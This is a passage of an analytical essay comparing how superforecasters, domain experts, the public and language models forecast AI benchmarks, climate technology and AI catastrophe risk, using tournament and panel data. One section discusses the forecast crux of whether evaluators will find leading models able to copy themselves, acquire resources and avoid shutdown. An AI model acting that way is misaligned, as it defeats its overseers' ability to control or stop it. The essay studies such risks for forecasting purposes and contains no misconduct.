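By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions were hard enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

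On AI, however, the groups were not equally accurate. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

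Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios of expert to superforecaster probability gives a Bayes factor of about 65, or 18 decibans, in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That is twice the gap, in decibans, between the two groups' median probabilities of extinction.

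This greatly overstates the evidence, because the four results are not independent. The same improvements in language models raised all of them. If we treat them as a single observation of average strength, the Bayes factor is 2.8, or 4.5 decibans. A fair estimate lies between the two figures.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

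In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. People may tend to specialise in technologies they expect to matter, though six questions are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Why a tie leaves the dispute open

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. With at most 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could have missed a weaker one. But if low estimates of AI risk came from skill at short-run forecasting, we would expect a clear correlation.

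However, participants who did well on another measure of skill, predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. Readers who want to trust the most skilful forecasters therefore have to decide which skill matters for predicting extinction, and that can't be determined from the tournament.

The typical superforecaster or expert failed to beat either of two simple rules on the resolved questions, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

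The no-change rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. It would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened. Good scores on questions like these are therefore poor evidence about who is right when the dispute is over a sharp break with the past.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and some could provide strong evidence for one group's views over the other's. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, that will be 9.5 decibans of evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, whereas if he doesn't, the evidence for the superforecasters' view will be less than half a deciban.

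### Mathematics came early

The expert panel that began in 2025 has already had some large surprises. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the panel's second survey in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040.

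OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The date was a surprise, though a forecast that gave the event a 60% chance can hardly be called a failure. A constant chance of about 6% a year gives a 60% chance by the end of 2040, and anyone who expected AI to keep improving should have put the chance in the first year even lower.

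Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to a similar miss. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most of the others, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. AI researchers had been further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

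The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% by 2030. By September 2026, AI had reached 94%, according to Todd.

FrontierMath has tiers of increasing difficulty, so this comparison is fair only if the forecast and the score cover the same tiers. They probably do, because Todd compares the 94% with forecasts made for the panel and gives a score of 40% for the end of 2025. That agrees with the 40.7% that Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, used to grade a separate forecasting survey. There is no similar check on the 94%, but it is so far above 75% that a modest mismatch in tiers wouldn't change the conclusion.

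### Who was most wrong?

In Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take between six and 18 months would have done well. Todd reports that, overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

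Todd chose which forecasts to score and has a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But Todd's ranking of experts and superforecasters agrees with the tournament's four AI results. Todd also counts the wrong predictions in the original argument, and says most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

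AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which explains part of the error. This was an ordinary factual disagreement, and a year of data largely resolved it.

People who worry about AI did well on some of these questions. Epoch AI describes 421 volunteers who forecast AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Months later, Todd expected a score of only 32% by the end of 2026.

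The volunteers' other results were mixed:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think benchmarks leave out much of what makes a worker useful. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores therefore do little to show who is right about AGI, let alone about extinction.

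Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar limit in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known forecast from the concerned side that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before co-writing *AI 2027*. The 2021 forecast correctly described text predictors turning into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves, then into agents. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Whether powerful AI leads to catastrophe depends partly on how companies and governments respond to it, so accurate technical predictions are evidence on only part of the question.

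### Did the superforecasters catch up?

Since superforecasters underestimated AI by more, they should have revised their forecasts by more. The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, offers a direct test because it repeated a question from summer 2025. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these averages for people who answered both times:

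| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. The level that superforecasters most often chose as the likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 by 2026.

The superforecasters' rise is too large to be chance, but the narrowing of the gap might be. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, which suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9. Even if all 60 of the panel's superforecasters answered twice, the difference between the two groups' changes (0.19) would have a standard error of about 0.13. Participants also moved in both directions, with 15% raising their answer by more than one level and 11% lowering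 it by more than one.

The same survey was the first to ask when AGI would arrive, so the three-year gap between the experts' median (2050) and the superforecasters' (2047) can't show whether the groups have come closer. The tenth survey, in June and July, didn't repeat the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth survey, reports that the groups mostly agreed and that experts expected more progress where they differed. By the eighth survey, superforecasters expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than experts did, which hints that the groups' relative positions have shifted.

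Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In the eighth survey, they predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed three weeks later.

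Superforecasters and experts agree about the size of AI's impact but still disagree about whether it will be good. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

### What became of the 2023 cruxes

The best crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Evaluations since then have measured parts of this. METR's results show models completing longer and longer tasks without help, and OpenAI raised its rating of its own models' autonomy from low to medium by the end of 2025, as the volunteers in Epoch AI's account had expected. Neither result amounts to the finding that participants were asked to forecast, because completing a long software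 task is much easier than surviving on the internet while people try to shut the model down, and OpenAI isn't an independent evaluator.

Suppose this progress has led both Yael, who put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, who put it at 0.20%, to give the finding a 60% chance. Their answers from 2023 then imply these new estimates:

Yael: 0.6 × 30.5% + 0.4 × 19.4% = 26.1%

Blake: 0.6 × 0.22% + 0.4 × 0.196% = 0.21%

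The gap would grow from 22.7 to 25.9 percentage points, even though both had responded to the evidence exactly as they said they would. If the finding looks no more likely than it did in 2023, more than three years without it should have lowered Yael's estimate to about 21%. Changes this small would be hard to detect in a new survey of the participants. Tetlock could test whether his experts changed their views as they had said they would because the Soviet Union had collapsed, but the METR question remains open until 2030.

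Another crux was whether governments would require tests before an AI system's release, and they have moved closer to doing so. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's experts and superforecasters had both just given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The suspension didn't count because it came after the models' release.

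The median participant in each 2023 group expected that mandatory testing would not change their estimate. But several concerned participants reacted more strongly than that to the policy news of 2023, so some of them might well be less worried now than their answers implied.

The most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Recent public statements by people in that field are evidence against such a drop. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) treats this figure as a sign that such numbers have become mainstream. Days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher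 Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

These statements come from people who chose to speak out, so they can't replace a survey. But if the five researchers stay as worried as they were, the 2023 answers again predict a wider gap.

### Catastrophe after four years

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports what the panel's experts thought in May and June 2026 about the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. It also gives forecasts from four leading language models. The 2022 tournament asked almost the same question:

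| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Language models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In log-odds, the panel experts' 5% by 2100 is almost exactly halfway between the tournament's two groups. The 2026 experts are different people, whom the organisers recruited in a different way, so this doesn't by itself show that experts have moved towards the superforecasters. The experts' median could have fallen because the new group was less worried to begin with.

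The estimates for 2030 are close, but the tournament's experts were looking eight years ahead and the panel's less than five. The panel's estimates therefore imply a risk per year until 2030 about one and a half times as high, even though the panel's experts gave lower estimates for the century.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters' accuracy on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. Yet the four language models' median estimate of AI risk for 2100 is nearly the same as that of the 2022 AI experts, and six times the superforecasters'. Skill at short-run forecasting evidently doesn't have to lead to a low estimate of AI risk.

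The models learned from text that includes people's arguments about AI risk, so their estimates are not independent evidence. The estimates also differ between models, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

The institute hasn't highlighted a median for the panel's superforecasters, and even that would come from a partly different group of people from the tournament's. The surest way to find out whether the original gap has closed would be to ask the tournament's participants the same extinction question again. The institute followed up with a few of them in May 2023, before AI won gold at the mathematics olympiad or solved a Millennium Prize problem.
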